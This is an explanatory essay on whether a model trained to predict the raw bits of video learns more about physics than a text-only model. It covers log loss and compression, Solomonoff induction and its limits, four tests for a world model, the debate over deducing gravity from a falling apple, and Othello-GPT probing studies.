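# Next-Bit Prediction on Raw Data: Can Video Teach a Model What Text Cannot?

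## The question and the terms it needs

Next-bit prediction trains a model on a stream of data. The model reads the stream from the start and, before each bit, gives a probability that the bit will be a 1. Training adjusts the model to give higher probabilities to the bits that actually come. Large language models are trained in nearly the same way, but on text, and they predict a word or a piece of a word at a time. Computers store films, songs and novels as zeros and ones, so a model can in principle learn to continue any of them.

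The question is whether a model trained on video ends up with a richer model of physical reality than a text-only model of the same size, or at least with something that the text-only model lacks. The video model would train on the bytes of millions of short, wordless clips in which cups fall off tables, balls collide and water runs down drains. The text-only model would train on everything that people have written about such events, including mechanics textbooks, accident reports and novels in which somebody drops a glass. Its training data would include the value of gravitational acceleration many times, but no picture of anything falling.

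Researchers disagree about how far text alone can go, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes both sides in her essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that text is "actually a projection of the world", so a network that learns to predict text also learns a compressed representation of the world behind it. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, and the philosopher Jacob Browning argue that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence, however long it trains. Neither view settles the case of the two models. Even if language falls short, predicting the bits of video may not make up the difference, and LeCun himself thinks that predicting pixels is the wrong way to learn from video.

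### Bits, bytes, pixels and tokens

A bit is a single 0 or 1. A byte is eight bits in a row, which gives 256 possible values. In a greyscale image one byte usually records the brightness of one pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour pixel usually takes three bytes. A tiny greyscale clip of 64 by 64 pixels, ten seconds long at 25 frames a second, therefore comes to 1,024,000 bytes, or a little over eight million bits. A page of English prose takes perhaps three thousand bytes. (Video files on a phone or a website are much smaller than their pixel count suggests, because software has already squeezed out the repetition. The bytes of such a file no longer line up with pixels.)

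The unit that a model reads and predicts is its token. In a language model a token is typically a word or part of one, but it can equally be a byte, or a code number that stands for a patch of an image. Whatever the unit, the chain rule of probability turns a whole sequence into a series of next-step predictions:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". The probability of an entire clip is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given everything before it. A model that supplies every factor on the right therefore assigns a probability to every possible clip, and to every possible ending of a clip that has already begun. The rule holds for parts of any size. The probability of a byte is the product of the conditional probabilities of its eight bits, so predicting the next byte means predicting the next bit eight times, and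 predicting a whole colour pixel takes twenty-four such predictions.

### Log loss and compression

The usual score for such predictions is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. If the model gave the actual next bit a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.15 bits. At 0.5 the loss is 1 bit, and at 0.1 it is 3.3 bits. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the loss on a sequence is the sum of the losses at each step. For three bits predicted at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the total loss is 1 + 0.32 + 0.15 = 1.47 bits, which is also minus the logarithm of 0.36, the product of the three probabilities.

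Confidence lowers the loss only when it is justified. If a model always assigns probability 0.9 to the bit it predicts and is right 90% of the time, its average loss is 0.47 bits per step. If it is right only half the time, its average loss is 1.74 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit it would get by always assigning 0.5.

These bits are the same bits that fill a disk. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes how arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a file compressor. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and cuts it in two in proportion to the model's probabilities for the next bit, so if "1" has probability 0.9, it gets nine tenths of the length. The encoder keeps the piece that matches the actual bit, cuts that piece according to the next probabilities, and repeats until the data ends. The length of the final piece equals the probability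 the model gave to the whole sequence. The encoder then writes down a binary number that identifies this piece. This takes about −log₂ of the piece's length in digits, plus two at most, so a wider piece needs fewer digits. A receiver with the same model can repeat the cuts, check at each step which piece contains the number, and recover the original exactly.

If a model assigns probability 0.9 to its guess for each of 1,000 bits and every guess is right, the bits compress to about 152. If one guess in ten is wrong, they compress to about 469. At probability 0.5, they do not compress at all.

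A compressor such as gzip can also serve as a predictor if we treat a continuation as more probable the fewer bits it adds to the compressed file. If one possible next symbol adds three bits and another adds five, they get weights of 1/8 and 1/32, so the first is four times as likely. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces the discussion of this equivalence to Claude Shannon's papers of 1948 and 1951. In practice, the equivalence lets researchers calculate a model's compression rate without running the encoder. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) gives this rate as the original bits per token divided by the average loss. If a clip stores each pixel in 8 bits and the model's average loss is 2 bits per pixel, the clip shrinks to a quarter of its size. If every computer program counts as a candidate predictor, the same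 link between short descriptions and good predictions leads to Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that no machine can run.

However, log loss weighs all bits equally. A bit saved by predicting the grain of a grey wall counts as much as a bit saved by predicting the path of a falling cup, and most clips contain much more background than moving objects. A low loss therefore does not by itself show which regularities the model has learned.

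### Four tests of a world model

Researchers use the term "world model" for what they hope to find behind a low loss. The term has no agreed meaning, as both *Beyond World Models* (2025) and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, point out. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms hold working models of their surroundings and use them to try out events in advance. Current definitions differ on whether a world model must include actions. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) define it as a model that gives probabilities for the next state and the next observation, given the present state and what an agent does. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require only that a network represent the current state.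 They also refuse to infer a world model from accuracy. A program with a big enough lookup table can predict every next board in tic-tac-toe, but it would be odd to say it has a model of the game.

A working definition can leave room for both. A world model is internal structure that tracks the state of a situation and how it changes, and there are four tests for it, each harder than the one before:

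- the model predicts familiar cases;
- a researcher can read the state from the model's internals;
- the predictions stay right out of distribution, that is, under conditions that the training data did not cover;
- the model gives right answers about interventions, changes that somebody makes to the system from outside.

With a pendulum, for example, a model can pass one of these and fail the next. *Extrapolation and learning equations* (2016) describes a pendulum's state by its angle θ and its angular velocity, the rate at which the angle changes. Without friction, one equation determines how these change, angular acceleration = −(g/L) sin θ, where g is the strength of gravity and L is the length of the string. *Physics-based polynomial neural networks for one-shot learning of dynamical systems* (2020) films a real pendulum at ten frames a second and gets an angle from every frame, but no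 single frame shows the velocity, so a model has to work it out by comparing frames.

Predicting the next frame of a familiar kind of clip takes very little physics. The model can match the last few frames to a similar swing in its training data and copy what followed, or it can use a rule that is slightly wrong. The school formula for a pendulum's period ignores the width of the swing, and *Finding the period of a simple pendulum* (2018) calculates the resulting error. For swings of up to 45 degrees it stays under 4 per cent, which is too small to notice from one frame to the next. But after about 13 full swings from 45 degrees, the prediction is half a period out of step, so the predicted pendulum is at one end of its arc when the exact one is at the other. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) puts models that are accurate one step ahead, on data like their training data, on a lower level than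 models whose predictions stay consistent over many steps.

Researchers use probes to look for the state inside a network. They record the network's activations while it processes clips, then fit a simple function, usually a linear one, that turns the activations into an angle and a velocity. The fit may well fail if the model merely copies old swings. Li and colleagues describe two ways a good fit can still mislead. First, the state may already have been readable in the input. By a theorem of the mathematician Floris Takens, a short run of measurements of a smooth system normally contains a distorted copy of its full state, and five measurements are enough for a state of two numbers. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model learned only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. Second, the network may contain the state without using it. To check, a researcher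 overwrites the angle inside the network and sees whether the bob moves to match in the predicted frames. *RolloutFaith* (2026) distinguishes such changes to a model's internals from changes to the environment, and only changes to the environment count as interventions in the fourth test.

A model can encode a pendulum's angle and velocity in readable form and still predict badly as soon as conditions change, because its rule for updating them is only a curve fitted to the training range. *Disentangled Generative Models for Robust Prediction of System Dynamics* (2021) shows how to test for this. Its training clips show simulated pendulums with strings of 1.20 to 1.40 metres and gravity between 8 and 12 metres per second squared. An easy test extends these ranges to 1.45 metres and 12.5, and a hard one to 1.50 metres and 13. *Extrapolation and learning equations* demonstrates the failure without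 video, using angle and velocity as the input. An ordinary neural network fitted the pendulum inside the training range but quickly lost accuracy outside it, while a learner that found the equation itself did not. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) compare the gap to the one between Kepler and Newton. Kepler's ellipses described the planets' paths with near-perfect precision, but Newton's laws could be used both to predict those paths and to solve problems that Kepler's geometry did not cover.

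Predicting the effect of an intervention is harder still. Suppose that in all the training clips, clocks with heavier pendulum bobs also have longer strings. A model can then predict the period from the size of the bob, even for clocks larger than any in the data, as long as weight and length grow together. If someone swaps the bob but keeps the length the same, the model's prediction will be wrong, because a pendulum's period does not depend on the mass of its bob. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) makes the general point that a high likelihood for sequences does not imply causal consistency. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a practical problem for testing, which is that a video model can accept a command and return a smooth, realistic clip that does not follow it. The tester therefore needs matched runs that differ only in the requested change, and has to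 measure the change that occurred in the same units as the change requested.

The order of the tests is only a rule of thumb. A model might perform well under new conditions but store the state in a form that a linear probe can't read. In that case, the probe's failure wouldn't show that the model lacks the state.

### Three questions in one

The comparison between the video model and the text-only model runs together three questions that can have different answers.

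Does video contain anything about the physical world that text lacks? This question is about the data alone, regardless of which learner uses it. A camera can record how each of a thousand splashes spread, which nobody has written down. But the fact that mass drops out of the pendulum's equation is in any mechanics textbook and isn't stated in any clip.

Can a learner with limited computing power extract this content by predicting what comes next? An encrypted copy of a clip contains everything the clip does, but no feasible predictor can distinguish it from random bits. Ordinary video is much easier to learn from, but its physics is mixed with lighting, texture, camera movement and sensor noise. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* states that internet video encodes object permanence and rigidity, among other things. It then makes a claim about extraction, that all this remains "latent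 and inaccessible within raw pixel space". Recent theory uses the term "structural information" for the part that a limited learner can extract.

Good video prediction does not establish whether a model is useful beyond video. A model might continue pendulum clips very well but be no help when someone asks in words whether a longer string will slow a clock, or when a robot has to catch the bob. Similarly, if a video model performs poorly, we still don't know whether the clips contained the relevant physics.

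### Raw data, latents and diffusion

"Raw" and "non-text" also mean different things. Raw data is data as a device recorded or stored it, in bytes, pixel values or audio samples, before any learned encoder has summarised it. Non-text data is any data other than writing. Most video generators train on data that is non-text but not raw, and the literature uses "raw" loosely. *VideoWorld* (2025) describes learning from "raw video data" by next-token prediction, but it uses "raw" to mean unlabelled, and its model works on compact visual representations.

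A compact code of this kind is a latent. A neural network called an encoder turns a frame or a clip into far fewer numbers than it has pixels, and a second network, the decoder, turns the numbers back into a picture. For a pendulum against a fixed background, the ideal latent would be one number per frame, the angle. *Interpretable Representation Learning from Videos using Nonlinear Priors* (2024) aims for this by building the equation of motion into the model's assumptions. If an encoder draws its codes from a fixed list, the codes can serve as tokens, and a model can predict them one after another as a language model predicts words. This saves a great deal of computation, but a model that sees only the codes cannot learn from anything the encoder discarded. In an approach called feature prediction, some models predict the latent and never turn it back into pixels.

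Most video generators use diffusion. During training, software adds random noise to an image or clip, often to its latent, and a network learns to remove it. To generate a clip, the network starts from pure noise and cleans it up over many steps. In flow matching, a closely related method, the network learns which direction to move a noisy sample to make it realistic. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a single model by Tong and colleagues that combines word-by-word prediction for text with flow matching for images and video. A diffusion model in its usual form gives no probability for a next bit, so its training loss is not a file size and cannot be compared with the log loss of a model that predicts bytes.

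## What an unlimited predictor could infer from raw video

If computing power is unlimited, only the data can hold a predictor back. The best case for learning physics from video is therefore about an ideal predictor, which reads the recorded bits of a clip and can work on each one for as long as it likes. The case rests on four premises:

- physical processes generated the video;
- the laws of those processes are short to state;
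- the best predictor uses the shortest adequate description of what it has seen;
- the shortest adequate description of a large amount of video includes the laws, because nothing else accounts for so many events in so few bits.

The best predictor of raw video would contain the laws of physics, without being told them, if the video comes from physical processes, the laws are short, and the shortest description of the data includes the true laws. Camera footage does come from physical processes, though cartoons don't. The known laws do seem short. Einstein's field equations for gravity fit on one line, although a machine that starts without any geometry would need much more than that line. A mathematical theory supports the preference for short descriptions, but the step from a short description to the true laws is much less certain.

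### Solomonoff induction

The theory measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but a program for the random digits has to contain all of them. This length is the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x:

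K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here p is a program and U is a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. A noise-free animation of a pendulum may fill millions of bits yet have low complexity, because a short program can contain the equation of motion, the starting angle and a routine that draws the bob.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a method of prediction. Imagine feeding the universal machine coin flips as its program. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program of 20 bits is one in 2²⁰, and every extra bit halves the chance. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output of this random program begins with x:

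M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

The sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to a shorter one. To predict the next bit of a clip, the method compares M for the clip so far plus a 1 with M for the clip so far plus a 0. Suppose only two programs fit the clip so far, one of 20 bits that continues with a 1 and one of 23 bits that continues with a 0. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the probability of a 1 is 8/9.

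The ideal predictor averages over every program that still fits the data, rather than keeping only the shortest one. Short programs dominate the average.

### What the error bound guarantees

Let μ be the true source of the bits, which gives each next bit some probability. The source may be random, as long as a program can compute its probabilities. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives a bound that Solomonoff published in 1978. Apart from a constant that depends on the machine,

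Σₜ E[ (M(1 | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − μ(1 | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))² ] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

(M here is rescaled so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to one.) The predictor's error at each step is the gap between its probability for a 1 and the true probability. Over an endless stream, the expected sum of the squared errors is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the source. Because this sum is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero. The predictor requires no advance information about the kind of source.

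If a program of 10,000 bits describes the source, the bound is about 3,466. A gap of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of steps with a gap that large is below 350,000. The 64-by-64-pixel clip from the last section has just over eight million bits, so such gaps could affect at most about 4 per cent of them. Over a thousand clips from the same source, the share falls to 0.004 per cent. Sensor noise doesn't count against the predictor, because the gaps are measured from the true probabilities, not from the bits that occurred.

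Hutter also counts wrong guesses. On a computable sequence without randomness, the expected number of wrong guesses by Solomonoff's method is finite. On a noisy sequence, even a predictor that knows μ keeps making mistakes. Solomonoff's method makes more, but the number of extra mistakes grows only with the square root of the number that predictor makes.

Under this bound, the errors can occur at any time. A source can behave simply for a year and then change, and its complexity K(μ) includes the complexity of that change. Rathmanner and Hutter give a second bound, for future errors only, which depends mainly on how complex the source is given everything seen so far. Their example is a picture of about a million bits that repeats forever. Before the first showing, the original bound allows errors in proportion to that million. After one showing, a short program can copy the picture, and hardly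 any errors remain. Similarly, a predictor that has seen many clips makes errors on a new one only to the extent that it contains something new.

These guarantees are for the exact method. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study how far they hold for a trained predictor that only approximates the ideal one. Let η be the trained predictor's excess log loss in bits, averaged over all sources in proportion to their prior weight. The extra squared error, averaged the same way, is also of order η. For a single source of complexity K, however, the extra error can reach the order of η × 2^K, and Li and Teng prove that this happens for infinitely many sources.

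The proof takes an opening sequence to which the ideal predictor assigns a very low probability, say one in a million, and replaces the predictions after it with coin flips. Replacing a million predictions this way adds at most one bit to the average loss, because the opening almost never occurs. But on a source that always begins with that opening, the modified predictor is useless for the next million steps. A model could likewise predict a physical effect badly if it is rare in the training clips, and the average log loss would barely rise.

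### The reference machine and computability

Complexity depends on the machine U. A program for one machine also runs on another if an interpreter comes first, so switching machines adds at most the length of the interpreter. That length is a constant c, the same for every string:

K on the second machine ≤ K on the first machine + c

A constant of 1,000 bits hardly matters next to a trillion bits of video, but it can change the ratio of two hypotheses' weights by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. For any string, somebody could design a machine on which the string's complexity is a single bit. Rathmanner and Hutter exclude such designs by assuming that natural machines have short interpreters for one another, but they admit that "natural" has no agreed definition. They also concede that when the data are short, a suitable choice of machine can make the method predict any continuation. Their remedy is to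 put prior knowledge, at the extreme all of science, in front of the data. That works, but a predictor that is supposed to learn physics from video alone can't use it.

No machine can carry out the method, because calculating M(x) requires knowing which of infinitely many programs print x. A program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may print the whole clip later or may run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine which. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, but it cannot determine how close it is. Some substitutes are computable. Levin complexity, for example, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, which eventually rules out programs that never finish. These substitutes still allow far more computation than real learners can use. Solomonoff called his own method a "gold standard" for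 measuring practical methods.

### The third frame of a falling apple

The best-known claim about such an ideal observer comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story that makes an argument. In the story, stars change in brightness, one per second, and encode a message of 4,194,304 bits. Humanity, whose average IQ in the story is 140, works out that the bits form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows. One of the two leading theories is that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second grid arrives and supports this theory, and a third provides information about acceleration. By then physicists have worked out most of the laws of the senders' universe.

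Yudkowsky then claims that in our own world, a superintelligence that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and is connected to a webcam would invent general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. General relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but the superintelligence would be directly considering it. A single frame might even be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

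Yudkowsky accepts that finite data limit what can be inferred, since each additional bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. But he puts the limit at what Solomonoff induction could extract, far above anything the people in the story achieve. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no mind will ever come close to that limit. Three colour frames of 640 by 480 pixels come to about 22 million bits, which would be plenty if the number of bits were all that mattered.

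In April 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, which argues against a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. In titotal's reading, the machine would rank Newton's law of gravitation near the top of its hypotheses after three frames of the apple, and would give general relativity a fairly high probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass. The post mentions the weaker reading, that the machine would merely come up with the equations, but dismisses it on the grounds that a monkey at a typewriter could do the same.

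titotal grants the machine a good deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the pattern on its skin shifts more in the middle than at the edges, and parts of it disappear on one side while new parts appear on the other. From this the machine could guess that the red patch is a solid object in three dimensions, seen in projection. A third frame shows that its speed changes. After that the returns diminish quickly, because most new pixels repeat what the earlier ones showed. A 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on contains a great many bits and hardly any information about the room.

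How much three frames could reveal about gravity is easy to calculate. Suppose that the camera takes 30 frames a second and that the apple's height in three consecutive frames is x₁, x₂ and x₃, measured downwards. The starting position and speed cancel out of the second difference:

x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁ = g × (1/30 s)² = 9.81/900 m ≈ 11 mm

If each position has an independent error of 1 mm, the errors combine to √(1² + 2² + 1²) ≈ 2.4 mm, so three frames give the strength of gravity, g, to within about 20 per cent. Testing whether the acceleration is constant takes at least a fourth frame, because a parabola fits any three points exactly. After fifteen frames, in which the apple falls about a metre, the best-fitting parabola gives g to within about 0.3 per cent.

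This assumes that the predictor can convert pixels into millimetres and frames into seconds, but the clip alone doesn't provide either conversion. A small apple close to the camera looks like a big one farther away, and raw pixel values don't record the frame rate. The frames determine the acceleration only in pixels per frame squared.

For a slow object near the ground, general relativity corrects Newton's prediction by about one part in a billion. On a second difference of 11 mm, that is less than a tenth of the width of an atom. Reducing the error to that size by averaging would take about 10¹⁷ repeated three-frame clips. Even that many would not help distinguish the two theories, because the correction mostly amounts to a very slightly different value of g, which the predictor has to fit to the data anyway.

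Newton's law of gravity is nearly as hard to see. Under it, apples attract each other, but two apples in a webcam picture fall side by side without visibly approaching. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, the attraction is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. If nothing else acted on them, each would move about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure for this distance is about a tenth as large, apparently because the post doesn't divide the force by the apple's mass, but the conclusion stands.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times the force of this attraction. To measure the attraction between two balls, Henry Cavendish had to build a shielded apparatus, which a passive viewer can't do.

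The apple's fall has simpler explanations than Newton's. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, objects might accelerate by nature, or the camera might be in a rocket with its engine running. Newton's explanation needs an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude more massive than the apple, and titotal argues that Ockham's razor counts heavily against it. But the rocket example fits titotal's argument poorly, because Einstein's path to general relativity started from the observation that steady acceleration and uniform gravity look the same from inside a closed room.

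At the end of the post, titotal reveals that both pictures, the apple and the grass, are computer graphics. The code that made them contained neither Newton's law of gravitation nor Einstein's theory.

### Different laws, same pixels

The replies to titotal mostly concern the prior. One commenter points out that the force law Gm₁m₂/r² follows exactly from Newton's theory and approximately from Einstein's, so observing it favours neither, and their ranking depends on which is simpler. The commenter thinks general relativity might be as simple as Newton's theory, or simpler, to a mind used to curved geometry. titotal answers that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols, and that anyone simulating a falling apple would just program a constant downward force. The commenter objects that this confuses how quickly a theory can be computed with how briefly it can be stated.

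The commenter is right about running time. Solomonoff's prior weights programs by length, regardless of how long they take to run, so a short program that simulates a whole universe to produce one apple is a legitimate candidate. But every candidate has to output pixels, and an equation alone can't do that. The program also needs a method for solving the equation, initial conditions, a simulated camera, and the rules by which the camera turns light into bytes. A program that moves a red, textured patch along a parabola doesn't need most of this, so it may well be the shorter program for three frames.

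According to another reply in the same thread, a purely Newtonian world couldn't contain apples, because apples need chemistry, and a machine searching for laws under which life can arise would find quantum mechanics and relativity. titotal's rendered apple is a fair counterexample if the predictor's hypotheses include computer graphics. The reply is stronger if the predictor must also explain how there came to be someone to render the apple. The answer then depends on which complete account of the world is shorter, and nobody has calculated that.

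Two hypotheses that give every frame the same probability keep the ratio of weights they started with. If the program with general relativity is 100 bits longer than the one with Newton's law, its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the other's both before the first frame and after the millionth. Only data that the two theories predict differently can change the ratio, such as the slow turning of Mercury's orbit or the bending of starlight near the sun.

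Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim is true but gives little information about the apple. Solomonoff induction gives every computable hypothesis some weight from the start, so it is already considering general relativity before the webcam is switched on. For "direct consideration" to mean more than that, the weight would have to pass some threshold, and three frames can't raise general relativity's weight above that of Newton's theory or simple constant acceleration. titotal is actually attacking the claim that the frames would make Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity probable, and on that claim titotal has the stronger argument.

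The error bound doesn't help here either, because it only concerns the probabilities of bits. It guarantees that the mixture of programs eventually predicts as well as the true source, but not that most of the weight ends up on a program that contains the true law. Where several laws give the same pixels, the mixture can predict perfectly without putting most of its weight on any one of them.

A large and varied collection of video would be much better evidence for general physical laws than three frames. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a special rule for each kind of event takes 200 bits, whereas a general mechanics takes 10,000 bits once and then 50 bits per kind of event. The general mechanics gives the shorter description once there are at least 67 kinds of event, and with thousands of kinds the special rules are much longer. Footage of falling cups, swings, splashes and collisions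 would therefore lead an ideal predictor towards common laws of motion. The argument doesn't apply to laws that make no difference to the pixels. Everyday footage would support Newtonian mechanics and something about how light behaves, but it provides almost no evidence for general relativity.

### Equations and variables recovered from video

Researchers have built programs that recover laws from video, under much easier conditions than the ideal predictor faces. In *Symbolic Pregression* (2020), Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark used synthetic clips of moving objects. Their network compressed each frame into a few numbers from which it could redraw the picture. They trained it so that these numbers changed over time as simply and predictably as possible. A separate search then looked for short equations that describe the changes. The method found the objects' ordinary coordinates and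 their equations of motion, even when a simulated lens had warped the picture. It did not predict bits, and the designers built the preference for simple laws into the training objective.

In *Automated Discovery of Fundamental Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2022), Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University asked how many numbers it takes to describe a system seen only on video. They trained a network to compress frames into a short internal code and predict the pixels of upcoming frames from it, then estimated how many independent numbers the code used. For a double pendulum, whose state consists of two angles and two angular velocities, the estimate was 4.7, against a true value of 4. For flames in a fireplace, where the true value is unknown, the estimate was 24.

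When the team reduced the double pendulum's code to four variables, two of them corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. The researchers could not work out what the other two meant, although the network predicted well with them. Any reversible mixture of angles and velocities contains the same information, so training a network to predict accurately does not favor the variables that physicists use.

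## What text tells a model about the physical world

A text-only model doesn't have to discover the right variables for a pendulum, because mechanics textbooks name the angle and angular velocity and give the equation that connects them. But nothing in its training data shows what a pendulum is. How much this matters depends partly on what counts as knowing something about the world.

### The octopus and the coconut catapult

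Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that no amount of text can teach a system what the text means. They call the observable side of language its form, which includes sounds, marks on a page and the bytes of a file. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, which pairs each expression in E with the communicative intents in I that it can serve. A language model's training data contains expressions but no such pairs, so in their view the model has nothing to learn the relation from.

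Bender and Koller illustrate the limits of learning from text alone with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but over time it learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. O handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it, O can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that when A talked about ropes and nails. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. They say that O fails here, because a useful answer requires connecting words to real objects.

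They also gave the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots produce sensible advice. That alone doesn't refute the argument, because there is plenty of written advice about bears and most current models were also trained on pictures.

The argument is weaker where Bender and Koller say that O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people constantly have new things to communicate. O might instead find a compact set of regularities that also covers new messages, as the ideal predictor in the last section would. If A and B write often enough about ropes, weights and throws, a short description of their messages may well include some mechanics. O could then work out that a longer throwing arm sends the coconut farther, and still be unable to pick out a coconut from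 a row of objects. The octopus test is therefore a good argument that text alone doesn't fix what words refer to, but a much weaker one that text can't convey how things behave.

Bender and Koller come close to conceding this in a second example. They imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub and then asked to run a program. They expect it to fail, because the code doesn't show what programs do. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could learn the meaning of Java from these tests, provided its developers equip it to recognise them. Physics textbooks similarly contain problems with numerical answers.

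### Text as an incomplete record

Another objection is that people write down only a small part of what happens. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues that many physical problems can't be turned into problems about symbols. Two people can play a board game entirely with pen and paper, but nobody can sweep a floor or wash dishes that way.

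Spiegel also explains how a model could sound knowledgeable without any physical understanding. "The fridge is in the apple" is grammatical, but people recognize it as absurd because they know how big fridges are. A model could avoid the sentence by learning a special grammatical rule that allows apples to be in fridges but not the reverse. With enough text, it could learn a similar rule for every such pair. Spiegel conjectures that language models do something like this, but he does not measure it directly.

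He thinks text leaves a gap, but he doesn't think that adding a video predictor to a language model would fill it. Developers of many multimodal systems train separate modules for language, vision and action and join them through a shared latent space. In his view this cuts the natural connections between the senses, because much of what a concept involves ends up in the separate decoders instead of the shared space. He would rather have a single system that learns by acting in an environment.

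The forum post *LLMs are stuck in Plato's cave* argues more modestly that learning from text alone is possible but very inefficient. Its author describes trying to read a Korean leaflet at a temple festival without knowing any of the words. A language model starts with even less, since it has never seen, heard or touched anything the words might describe. The post then quotes an encyclopaedia's description of an elephant next to a distorted picture that fits it. The author accepts that unlimited data and computing power might make up for the inefficiency.

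### Othello-GPT

A board game provides a cleaner test of what a model can infer about things absent from its data. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello games. Each transcript lists the tiles where the players placed their discs, such as C4 and then H6. A move flips any opposing discs that it traps between two of the player's own, so the colour of a disc late in the game can depend on many earlier moves. The training data contained no boards, no rules, and no statement that C4 lies next to B4.

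After training on 20 million random games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93 per cent before training. The team then removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained a new model on the rest. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent, so memorised transcripts can't explain the result.

The researchers looked for the board inside the network by training probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty from the activations. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained copy of the network. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe classified one tile as a different colour. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which suggests that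 the model uses the information the probe detects.

The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify tiles as black or white. "Black" means "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones, so such a probe has to combine whose tile it is with whether the move is odd or even, which no linear function can do. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues instead trained linear probes to classify tiles as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. These probes were highly accurate by the fourth layer.

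Later work found that other models also represent the board internally. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the board appears in linear form even in a transformer with a single layer and one attention head, and becomes clearer with depth. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

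However, a model can encode the Othello board without relying on it for other tasks. Vafa and colleagues took models that made legal Othello moves nearly 100 per cent of the time and trained them further on small new tasks with randomly generated answers. If a model relies on the board, it should give the same answer for two transcripts that lead to the same board. The models did poorly on this test, and worse than on a simpler problem in which the hidden state was a position on a line of points.

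Spiegel raises a different objection to drawing conclusions about language from Othello. A transcript determines the board completely, whereas a description of a room leaves most of the room out. He also mentions a rule someone found in Othello-GPT: if B4 doesn't appear before A4 in the transcript, B4 is empty. The rule is often but not always true, so at least part of the model's success comes from shortcuts that work on typical games. Othello-GPT still shows that predicting the next token can lead a network to track a state it never observes, though the experiment covers only cases where the sequence contains enough information to work out the state.

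### Places, dates and colours

Ordinary text also contains a good deal of geography. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark ran the names of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines through Llama 2, a family of text-only models. They fitted linear probes to predict a latitude and longitude or a date from the models' activations, then tested the probes on names left out of the fitting. The probes placed cities roughly where they belong on the map and historical figures in roughly the right period. The facts behind these predictions were in the text, since people constantly write down locations and dates, and neighbouring towns tend to appear in the same documents. The result shows that the models gathered these scattered facts into something like a map.

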